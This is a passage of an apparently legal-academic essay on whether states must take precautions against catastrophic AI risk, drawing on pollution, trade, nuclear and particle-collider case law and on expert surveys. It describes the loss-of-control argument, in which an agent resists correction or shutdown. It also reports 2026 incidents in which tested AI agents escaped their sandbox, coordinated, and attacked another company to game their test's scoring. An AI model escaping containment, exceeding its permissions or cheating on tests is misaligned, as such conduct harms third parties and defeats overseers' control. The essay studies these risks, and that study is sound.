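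Their stronger argument is the number and standing of the experts who are alarmed. They compare these experts with the small island states in the climate negotiations of 1991, when the science was less firm than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador said of waiting for conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The comparison explains well why delay can be fatal, but it does not establish that the warnings about AI are as well founded as the climate warnings were in 1991.

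### Two pollution cases in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights has twice decided what a government owes people under the European Convention on Human Rights when scientists cannot determine exactly how pollution affected them.

The earlier case began at a gold works in Baia Mare, Romania. In January 2000 a dam broke there and released about 100,000 cubic metres of water contaminated with cyanide, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. The Council of Europe's *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) reports Hungary's estimate that the leak killed 1,000 tonnes of fish. Romania then gave the company new permits to keep storing chemicals in the same reservoir. Vasile Tătar believed the pollution had given his son asthma, but the authorities dismissed his complaints.

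Tătar and his son invoked the right to life, but the court decided the case under the right to respect for private and family life, as ECHR Blog's *Environmental Pollution Judgment* (2009) explains. It found that Romania had not properly evaluated the risks of the extraction method or given the public access to the scientific studies, and it referred twice to the precautionary principle. Romania lost even though the applicants could not prove that cyanide had caused the asthma. Druzin and colleagues cite the case in support of a precautionary right to life. The judgment rested on a different right, but this is only a slight stretch because the court has since said that the duties under the two rights largely overlap for dangerous activities.

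The European Court of Human Rights decided *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) on the basis of the right to life. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and private individuals had dumped, buried and burned waste, some of it hazardous, around Naples and Caserta, in an area known as the Terra dei Fuochi (Land of Fires). About 2.9 million people live in its 90 municipalities. A parliamentary commission reported in 1996 that the authorities had known of illegal dumping since at least 1988, and cited a health study that found cancer deaths had doubled in 35 municipalities. In 1997 an informer told Parliament that hazardous waste was being systematically buried, but his testimony remained a state secret until 2013.

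Italy did not appear to contest that dioxins and heavy metals endanger health, but it argued that nobody had proved the pollution had caused any particular applicant's illness. According to the registry's summary of the judgment, the court held that uncertainty about the precise effects on an applicant's health did not remove the state's duty to protect. Blackstone Chambers, a group of London barristers, attributes this conclusion to a precautionary approach, and Heri (2025), on the blog Strasbourg Observers, calls it a "risk-based approach to causality". The court found that Italy had not responded with the diligence the situation required. It gave the government two years to adopt a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform.

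Parts of this judgment would help a resident of a European host state who complained about frontier AI. The court applies the right to life to any activity, public or private, that may endanger life, so the claim would not fail merely because AI is not pollution. The dumping in Italy was also illegal and unregulated, whereas most of the court's earlier cases involved regulated industries, so a government could hardly defend itself by saying that it had never regulated AI.

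The resident would have more trouble with the court's requirement of a "real and imminent" risk. A real risk is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and an imminent risk is close both physically and in time. In the Italian and Romanian cases, everyone knew that dioxins and cyanide are poisonous, and the uncertainty was about whom the poison had harmed and how. With catastrophic AI risk, experts dispute whether the hazard exists. *Tătar* and *Cannavacciuolo* therefore support precaution about the effects of a known danger, and a claimant would need a further argument to extend them to a danger that some experts consider imaginary.

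Even when a claimant wins, the court leaves the choice of measures largely to the state and will not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. A ruling on AI would therefore be more likely to require a serious assessment and a coherent plan than a halt to training.

### People outside the state's territory

The European cases are of little help to a neighbouring state that wants protection for its own people. In *Cannavacciuolo* the European Court of Human Rights described the duty as safeguarding "those within their jurisdiction", which ordinarily means people on the state's own territory. The Baia Mare spill killed fish in Hungary, but the successful complaint came from residents of Romania. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), young people in Portugal complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of 32 other countries as well as their own. The court rejected the complaints against the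 other countries because the applicants were not within those countries' jurisdiction. It would presumably reject a Portuguese citizen's complaint against Germany about a model being trained there for the same reason.

The Inter-American Court took a broader view in 2017. It held that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity originates in its territory or under its authority or effective control. Druzin and colleagues say that this "clearly" applies to any threat to life, including AI. Their argument is attractive because a death caused from across a border is just as serious if the cause is software. But the opinion is advisory and was about environmental damage.

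The territorial limit matters less for the worst risks. A catastrophe that threatened humanity would also threaten the host state's residents, whom the state must protect under any reading of the right to life. Adequate measures to protect them would also benefit the neighbour's population, but the neighbour's citizens would have to rely on people in the host state to bring the case. This indirect protection could fail when a danger falls mainly on foreigners, such as a cyberattack on another country's hospitals.

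### What states have said

The objection that precaution belongs to environmental law would be much weaker if states treated precaution about AI as a legal duty. The wording of official statements matters because it can show what states believe the law requires, and a customary rule depends partly on that belief.

Several governments have accepted that the risk deserves attention. In September 2023 the United Kingdom's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". At the AI Safety Summit that November, China's representative called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable". The summit's Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China both joined, describes many AI risks as inherently international and "best addressed through international cooperation". A neighbouring state could use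 these statements to show that governments knew of the warnings and took them seriously. None of them expresses a belief that the law requires precaution, since "should be a global priority" and "best addressed" are the language of policy.

The European Parliament came closer in 2017, when it called for safety evaluations of AI and robotics "in compliance with the precautionary principle". Precaution is already a legal principle in the European Union, so the phrase implies some obligation. But the resolution made recommendations about EU law, so it is little evidence of what governments outside the EU believe they are obliged to do.

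Treaties are better evidence of obligation. Druzin and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI as the first binding treaty on the technology's risks. Its parties must assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This requires them only to consider restrictions, and the duty depends on their own judgment of incompatibility, not on scientific uncertainty. The convention does not specifically address existential risk.

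American policy has moved away from precaution. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked existing AI policies that it regarded as "barriers to American AI innovation". A single government's policy does not prevent a customary rule from forming, but the United States hosts several leading AI developers, so its practice would weigh heavily in assessing any claim that such a rule exists.

The statements most useful to a neighbouring state may not concern AI. Coco and Dias report that Finland, France and the Netherlands have each described due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation as well as a principle. These are statements about law, and they support the view that the duty to prevent covers harm that travels through computers. But they concern due diligence in general, so a host state could accept them and still deny that diligence over software includes precaution.

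## What counts as a plausible indication of risk

Neither the 2011 Chamber nor the two later climate opinions defined the "plausible indications of potential risks" that a diligent state must not disregard. This matters for AI because a host state could accept the whole holding and still argue that the warnings it has heard are too weak to count.

The wording suggests a low bar. An indication is a sign, which is less than proof, and it is plausible if a reasonable person could believe it, even if the danger is not probable. "Potential" lowers the bar further, since a risk is already only a possibility. The Chamber did set a bar, though, because it could have written "any indication" and did not.

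The opinion contains a similar phrase in paragraph 146, where ITLOS's Chamber quoted article 206 of the law of the sea convention. Under that article, a state must assess a planned activity when it has "reasonable grounds for believing" that the activity may cause substantial pollution. This test depends on the state's own grounds for belief, whereas an indication can exist even if no official believes it. A government therefore could not avoid its duty under paragraph 131 by saying that it was unconvinced. Oddly, the Chamber seems to require less before a state must take precautions than before it must carry out an assessment, although the assessment would normally come first. The judges were probably not comparing the two phrases, so little can be inferred from the difference.

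### Missing evidence, lasting doubt and divided experts

Paragraph 131 applies where the scientific evidence is "insufficient". A government can be unsure about a risk for at least three reasons:

1. Insufficient evidence: the research is too scarce or too poor to support an adequate assessment of the risk.
2. Remaining uncertainty: researchers have done adequate work, and some doubt survives it.
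3. Expert disagreement: informed specialists reach incompatible conclusions, often from the same evidence.

The difference between insufficient evidence and remaining uncertainty decided a trade dispute over apples. Japan restricted imports of American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. World trade rules normally require sufficient scientific evidence for such a measure, but Article 5.7 of the agreement on food safety and plant health makes an exception where the relevant evidence "is insufficient". A government may then act provisionally on the information it has, but it must look for more and review the measure within a reasonable time. Prevost (2005) calls insufficiency the "trigger" of Article 5.7, and the apple dispute, *Japan – Apples* (2003), was the first case to deal with that requirement.

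Japan wanted the exception to cover both "new uncertainty", which arises when someone identifies a new risk, and "unresolved uncertainty", which persists despite extensive study. Japan said fire blight was mostly a case of unresolved uncertainty. The WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, rejected the argument. It held that insufficient evidence, not scientific uncertainty, triggers article 5.7, because the two concepts "are not interchangeable". Evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk, whether in numbers or in words. Japan lost because there were 200 years of studies and practical experience with fire blight, and the experts had strong and growing confidence in evidence that mature, symptomless apples carried a negligible risk.

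This suggests that doubt alone triggers nothing, which seems bad for the neighbour of an AI host, but the Appellate Body added a qualification that removes much of this difficulty. Even a large body of research can leave the evidence insufficient if it has not produced reliable or conclusive results. The test is whether the research can be used to assess the risk, not how much of it there is. Remaining uncertainty falls outside article 5.7 only when an adequate assessment is possible despite it, as it was for the apples.

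Expert disagreement was not really at issue in *Japan – Apples*, because the panel's experts largely agreed. Under the Appellate Body's reasoning, whether disagreement indicates insufficient evidence depends on its cause. It does if specialists disagree because nobody can reliably measure the hazard. If they have enough evidence for an adequate assessment but weigh it differently, the evidence counts as sufficient and the government has to choose between their conclusions.

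There are good reasons not to apply the ruling directly to the duty to prevent harm. Article 5.7 relieves a government of its usual burden of justifying a trade restriction, so a tribunal has reason to keep the exception narrow. Paragraph 131 does not relieve states of any burden. A trading state with sufficient evidence can still act if it bases its measure on a proper risk assessment. Similarly, a host state with sufficient evidence of serious danger is bound by the ordinary duty of prevention. The only state that a strict reading of "insufficient" would free from both precaution and ordinary prevention is therefore one that has enough evidence for an assessment, receives conflicting assessments from qualified people and adopts the more reassuring one. The Chamber probably did not mean to excuse such a state.

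The 1999 tuna order that the Chamber relied on also favours a wider reading. In it, ITLOS referred to "scientific uncertainty" about which conservation measures to take, although the parties had plenty of evidence and drew opposite conclusions from it. If that order already implied a link between diligence and precaution, as the Chamber thought, the link cannot be limited to fields with hardly any data. A host state would answer that both sides in the tuna case agreed the stock was badly depleted and disagreed about the remedy, whereas AI specialists disagree about whether the danger exists. It could add that drafters who want to cover every kind of doubt can say so, as the European Commission did in its guidance on precaution, which covers information that is "insufficient, inconclusive, or uncertain".

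On balance, the 2011 wording covers insufficient evidence and research that has failed to give reliable results. It also covers expert disagreement caused by a lack of reliable evidence. If the evidence is good and the experts still disagree, the neighbour has a stronger argument if it relies on the International Court of Justice's 2025 phrase, "scientific uncertainty".

### The lower limit in EU law

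In a dispute over farm antibiotics, EU judges set a lower limit on what counts as a plausible indication of risk. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics as additives in animal feed because doctors also used them to treat people. The Council feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant and that the resistance would pass to humans. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, and Alpharma, which made another of the four, sued to annul the ban.

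Pfizer had a respectable argument. Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* that the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned virginiamycin in feed. The committee thought a full risk assessment was impossible without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock. Danish doctors did not yet treat people with drugs from virginiamycin's family. But a Danish veterinary laboratory had warned that resistance could spread, and a study on live rats had provided new evidence that it could move from animals to people.

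The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002 and rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a case summary by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The court explained the limits of precaution in the same terms in *Pfizer* and in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), which it decided the same day. An authority need not wait until a risk is fully apparent, but it may not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they do not prove it.

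The court also rejected zero risk as a standard, because nobody can prove scientifically that antibiotics in feed carry no present or future danger. This helps clarify what "plausible indications" means. If nobody can ever prove that a product is harmless, then every product lacks such proof, and the lack of it cannot count as an indication of risk.

The court upheld the ban despite the committee's doubts. Segnana reports that an EU institution may disregard its scientific advisers if it gives reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate" with their opinion. The court thought scientists should inform the decision, but politically accountable bodies should decide how much risk society accepts. A warning can therefore pass the lower limit even if the official advisers are unpersuaded, as long as it has its own supporting data.

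However, *Pfizer* concerns when an authority may act, whereas the 2011 holding concerns when a state must act, and the two thresholds may differ. For bans and other burdensome measures, the duty probably should not begin below the level at which action is lawful, since it would be strange to blame a state for not imposing a ban that a court would have struck down. But nothing in *Pfizer* prevents an authority from spending a little money to check a conjecture, and the Chamber ruled out only disregard. A warning could therefore be too weak to justify a ban but strong enough that a careful government would look into it.

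### Residual risk and the range of opinion

German nuclear law is closer to the problem because it governs what authorities must do before licensing a dangerous plant. The Atomic Energy Act allows a licence only if the applicant takes "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) arose from a fast breeder reactor that had received its first partial construction permit in December 1972.

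The court did not read that clause literally. A literal reading might forbid nuclear power, since some accident is always conceivable. The court reasoned that requiring a legislature to exclude every danger with absolute certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and forbid almost all technology. The authorities must instead exclude damage as far as practical reason allows, based on the latest science. Citizens have to live with any danger beyond that point as residual risk.

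In *Kalkar*, residual risk is what remains after the operator has taken every precaution that is necessary given current science. A host state that has required very little of its developers therefore cannot call all catastrophic AI risk residual.

In December 1985, the Federal Administrative Court ruled on the first partial licence for a nuclear plant at Wyhl. It held that precaution extends to harm that science can neither confirm nor rule out, where there is only a suspicion of danger. The licensing authority may not rely on practical engineering experience alone and must also consider purely theoretical calculations. It must take account of every tenable scientific opinion, so it may not simply adopt the prevailing view.

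Under *Wyhl*, the licensing authority makes the final assessment, and judges review it only within limits. The court did not say that the authority must adopt the most alarming tenable opinion. In 2008, a court hearing a challenge over the Biblis reactors still referred to *Wyhl* on judicial review, as a brief by the claimants' lawyer, Rülle-Hengesbach, records.

*Wyhl* would be the most useful of these national decisions to the neighbour of an AI host. Under its reasoning, a government that knew of a serious minority view could not dismiss it just because most experts disagreed. But the German courts were interpreting a strict statute about one industry, and other states have not agreed to be bound by it.

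### The collider cases

Claims that a physics experiment might destroy the Earth are a harder test of what "plausible" means. Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics warned that its high-energy proton collisions might create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the planet. They also feared strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. No harm could be more serious or irreversible, and the critics could describe how it would happen.

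CERN had asked physicists for safety reports, which they published in 2003 and 2008. The main argument of the 2008 report was that nature has already done the experiment:

1. Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, strike the Earth with energies as high as the collider's and higher.
2. Over the Earth's history they have caused as many such collisions as about 100,000 complete runs of the collider's research programme.
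3. The Earth still exists, so these collisions do not destroy planets.

The cosmic-ray argument has a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates on hitting the Earth keeps moving very fast and would probably fly straight through. The collider's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this in 2008 by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes of the dangerous kind. Astronomers can see very old ones that have survived being hit by cosmic rays. Most physicists also expected any such black hole to evaporate almost at once.

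In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in a federal court in Hawaii to stop the United States from taking part in the Large Hadron Collider until it had properly assessed the danger under American environmental law. The court dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* that September. It held that the collider was not a "major federal action" requiring an assessment, because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control the project. The judge acknowledged that the suit reflected a disagreement among scientists, but she did not need to examine that disagreement to decide the case.

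In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. A claimant who fears future harm must show a credible threat, and the court thought that Wagner had offered only speculation. It added that the American government did not control CERN, so an order against the government would not have removed the danger. The court was probably right about the speculation, but it did not engage with the physics, so its ruling gives little guidance on how to recognise a credible threat.

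The German Constitutional Court gave fuller reasons in February 2010. A German woman living in Zurich argued that the right to life obliged Germany, as a member of CERN, to use its influence there against the experiments. The court refused to take up her complaint because she had not given a coherent account of how the damage might occur. She had to engage with the opposing arguments at an adequate scientific level, and she could not rely on a general distrust of physical theory or on assumptions that contradicted the established knowledge of the field. The size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from these requirements, because otherwise anyone could block research by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

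The German court's reasoning that the size of a harm cannot make it plausible challenges some arguments about AI. Druzin and colleagues base the duty to regulate on the potential magnitude of the threat. They also say that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely, and claim only that the risk is unclear and that nobody can discount it. The size of a harm can still affect how much a state must do once there is some other reason to take the danger seriously.

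Eric Johnson, an American law professor, thought that courts could do better. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), written before both 2010 rulings, he accepted that judges cannot decide disputed questions of particle physics, but argued that they can examine how scientists arrived at their assurances of safety. A judge could ask whether the underlying theory is shaky, whether the work contains errors, whether the scientists were too ready to believe what suited them, and whether they had a conflict of interest.

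Johnson had reasons to distrust the assurances that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. Physicists had once said that no collider could create black holes. When newer theories suggested that this one might, they argued that the black holes should evaporate, and later added the argument from dense stars. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 report worked at CERN.

Johnson's questions are good ones to ask about the safety assurances, but they don't test the warning itself. The public learns little from a biased safety report, but the bias doesn't make a black hole more likely. Under the 2011 holding, Johnson's concerns would be a good reason to commission an independent review, which is cheap, but a much weaker reason to keep the machine switched off.

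An indication of risk can lose its plausibility as knowledge improves. The collider warning was plausible enough at first to deserve an answer, and physicists produced one that dealt with the strongest objection. A state that followed the question while it was open could reasonably stop worrying once it had a convincing answer, and it would not have disregarded the risk.

### Four possible tests

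No court has turned these decisions into a definition of "plausible indications". They suggest four tests, none of which works well alone.

The easiest test to meet is a stated mechanism, meaning an explanation of how the activity would cause the harm. In a footnote to *Japan – Apples*, the Appellate Body observed that "risk of cancer" has no significance by itself, whereas the "risk of cancer from smoking cigarettes" does. It also agreed that Japan's risk assessment was too general because it considered all the plants that can carry fire blight together instead of evaluating apple fruit separately. A mechanism test would admit the warning about antibiotics and exclude a vague fear of the unknown, but it would also admit the collider warning and a fair number of science fiction scenarios. If courts applied it strictly, it could also exclude real dangers. Doctors linked smoking to lung cancer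 by comparing patients, well before biologists could explain how smoking causes it.

A court could instead require observed precursors, which are smaller or earlier events of the kind that the warning predicts. The evidence that resistance could pass from animals to people was a precursor of the harm that the Council feared. This test has the advantage of admitting the warning about antibiotics and excluding the one about the collider. But some dangers may arrive all at once, and a state that waited for a precursor would be protected only if one happened to come first. *Wyhl* also counts against making precursors compulsory, since it requires authorities to consider theoretical work. People can also disagree about whether an event is a precursor, because someone has to show that it and the predicted harm would have the same cause.

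Support from qualified experts is the test closest to *Wyhl*. It would admit a serious minority warning and exclude fears that only laypeople hold. But it is hard to decide who is qualified. Particle physicists understood the collider best, but they also most wanted to use it. The effects of AI depend on economics and politics as well as engineering, so no single profession has all the relevant knowledge. Counting the experts on each side would not solve the problem either, because fifty scientists who repeat the same argument provide little more support for it than one.

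A court could also ask whether the developer or the state has acknowledged the danger. This fits *Corfu Channel*, where responsibility depended on what the state knew, and acknowledgement is often the easiest point to prove. A government that has publicly called a danger serious will struggle to call it far-fetched in court. But this test would exclude every danger that the responsible parties deny or hide, and it would reward them for keeping quiet. It could also include exaggerated dangers, since a company may overstate its product's power to impress investors. Commissioning a safety study should not count as an acknowledgement. Otherwise CERN's safety reports would have been evidence against it, and careful institutions would have a reason not to investigate.

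The decisions fit a combination of these tests better than any one of them. A warning should state a mechanism, at least in outline, because without one a government cannot know what to guard against. It should also have support from precursors, or from qualified experts who have addressed the best opposing arguments. An acknowledgement by the developer or the state would be useful evidence but not required. This combination would admit the warning about antibiotics and exclude the one about the collider, at least once physicists had answered it. However, the combination draws on trade law, EU law and national law, and an international court would be free to choose a different test.

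### The tests applied to AI

The warning that people could lose control of AI has a stated mechanism, in which a capable model pursues goals that its developers did not intend and resists their attempts to correct it or switch it off. Whether there have been precursors depends on how well the behaviour of present models predicts that of stronger ones, which specialists dispute. Expert support is much broader than it was for the collider warning. Druzin and colleagues' list of people who have expressed worry includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who run leading developers. Altman's and Hassabis's statements, together with the British government's statement to the UN in 2023, count as acknowledgement. Those who reject the warning also have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument, because nothing comparable has already happened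 in nature. The warning about loss of control therefore probably counts as a plausible indication. If so, a host state may not disregard it, though it may still conclude after a proper examination that the danger is small. A bare claim that AI must be dangerous because nobody fully understands it would not count. Warnings that depend entirely on future systems are harder to classify. Druzin and colleagues quote a description of a vetoed California bill as aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", and a host state would call harm from such models purely hypothetical.

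## What experts disagree about when they assess catastrophic AI risk

A host state that examines the warning about loss of control will ask specialists how serious it is and get incompatible answers. Before a court could use those answers, it would have to work out what the specialists disagree about. They disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, how likely that is, when it could happen, and which measures would help.

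An expert's view on one question about AI risk doesn't determine their view on the others. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that language models are unreliable and far from human-level intelligence. He still signed the 2023 open letter asking developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, so a lawyer who cited him only as a sceptic would mislead the court.

### Whether there is a mechanism

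The argument for loss of control begins with how developers build AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train agents to reach goals, but cannot yet check reliably which goals a model has learned.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that stays switched on and has more resources. Specialists call this instrumental convergence.
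3. A capable enough agent might therefore resist correction, although nobody intended that.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that the danger comes from AI systems that combine great ability with goals of their own. They propose building systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals. They invoke the precautionary principle to support this research policy, not as a claim about international law. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, Geoffrey Hinton thinks a hostile AI system could cause chaos just by talking to people, and could also design computer and biological viruses.

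Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, puts the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero. He argues that language models lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan properly, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He also thinks the wish to dominate comes from evolution and is not a necessary part of intelligence, and that engineers will design limits into more capable systems.

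LeCun's point about language models applies to some dangers more than others. A model can help someone make a pathogen without understanding the physical world as a person does, and the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that AI has already helped scientists design new viruses. His point about domination doesn't fully answer the argument for loss of control, which is that an AI could seek power because it helps achieve other goals, even if it has no desire for power itself. The real dispute is whether engineers can build the limits reliably. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that no existing technique gave quantitative guarantees of safety for advanced general-purpose models.

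The mechanism also depends on which catastrophe is at issue. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the collapse of civilisation from extinction, and notes that an event could kill billions of people without causing extinction. People live in widely scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has much more to explain. A neighbouring state would not need to show that extinction is possible, since mass death within its own borders would be enough for its claim.

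Some people who doubt the extinction warnings still warn of catastrophe. Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who used to work on safety at OpenAI, complains that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, but she also warns that using current AI models to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures, as Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reports. A host state could cite her against the extinction warnings, but hardly as evidence that it may leave AI unregulated.

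### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had joined the attack. A Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek adds that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the attack, and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

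These events are a precursor to loss of control from outside the laboratory, which the warning about it had mostly lacked. Agents acted against a third party without permission, they coordinated, and their developer did not notice in time to prevent it. A government can no longer say that such behaviour is only hypothetical.

The agents joined the attack mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to trick it. The evidence therefore shows them cheating on a task and causing harm along the way, but not seeking lasting power or resisting a shutdown. These facts fit two readings. People who fear loss of control will answer that their argument never required a wish for power, only a goal and too few limits, while skeptics will answer that the test environment was badly secured, which is an ordinary engineering failure with an ordinary remedy.

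Specialists also disagree about how far the incidents predict the behaviour of stronger systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, believes AI could kill everyone, yet Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes him as saying "the risk from present models is low". Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* that "we are very far away" from an AI that escapes and kills millions, and that he would worry more about an escaped virus. The two roughly agree about today's models but disagree about how much will change and how soon.

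### How likely a catastrophe is

The longest series of measurements comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth round, which the project conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

In the first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents gave a median probability of 5% that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* found the same median six years after the first round, and noted that another team's similar study had found 2%. In later rounds, respondents also estimated the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment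 of the human species", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Respondents in all four rounds also estimated when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Round | Respondents | Outcome in the question | Median probability | Even chance of machines outperforming people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 2061 |
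| 2022 | 738 | Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% | 2042 |

*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the fullest account of the 2024 figures. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The mean answer to the main question on extinction or disempowerment was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

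Opinion changed less between 2023 and 2024 than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift among respondents can move the median from 5% to 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that in the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, already gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

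The 2024 median of 10% answers a question about either extinction or permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, so it is not an estimate of extinction alone. A state that quoted the figure to a court would have to quote the whole question.

The survey had a 10% response rate, so the people who answered may differ from those who did not. A commenter in the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* objected to the 2023 round, which had a 15% response rate, on the grounds that researchers who see little danger may not have opened the survey. The bias could also run the other way. AI Impacts believes its 2024 sample underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences it drew on, and several of those researchers have been among the most outspoken in their alarm. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the opinions of the 1,580 published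 researchers who answered only suggest what the field as a whole thinks.

Portfolio also reports that 83% of respondents thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. When a different study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main worry, only 3% named existential risk. A host state will prefer to cite the 3% figure, but these results don't contradict one another, because a person can think a disaster 10% likely and still worry mostly about deepfakes.

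Experts' estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. A study by two groups at MIT, published in June 2026, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise their estimates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the study counted financial losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, as well as a million deaths or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The finding is therefore relevant to the duty to prevent, but it provides little evidence about the likelihood of mass death.

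### Forecasters who argued and still disagreed

Low response rates matter less when a study recruits its participants and has them discuss the question at length. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a 2022 tournament of AI specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The specialists' median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The two groups' estimates did not converge, despite months of discussion and rewards for persuasive reasoning.

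The institute later recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them study each other's arguments for several weeks. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. Both groups expected very powerful AI within the century, but they disagreed about whether it would be dangerous and how much evidence someone needs before believing in an unprecedented catastrophe. This suggests that a court would narrow the dispute very little by ordering the experts to confer.

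In 2025 the institute checked some of the tournament's shorter-range forecasts and found that specialists and superforecasters had both underestimated how fast AI would improve on several benchmarks, and that neither group had been clearly more accurate overall. The experts on its newer panel are similarly divided. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that, in 2025, a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it at most a 30% chance. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026). Independent mathematicians also claimed credit, but they too had used advanced models.

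This record is a reason not to rely on cautious forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It doesn't show that estimates of the risk of catastrophe are also too low, because a catastrophe requires more than an increase in ability.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Field (2025) tried to explain the gap in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts that found two camps. One sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees it as an agent that they may not be able to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the second step in the argument for loss of control, and those who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned.

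Field's survey links doubt about catastrophic risk to unfamiliarity with AI safety, but it does not establish that ignorance causes the doubt, as a neighbouring state would like to conclude. People who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, so their worry may have come before their knowledge. The sample was also small, and 78% of it agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A court could still reasonably ask a witness who dismisses the danger whether they know the argument for it.

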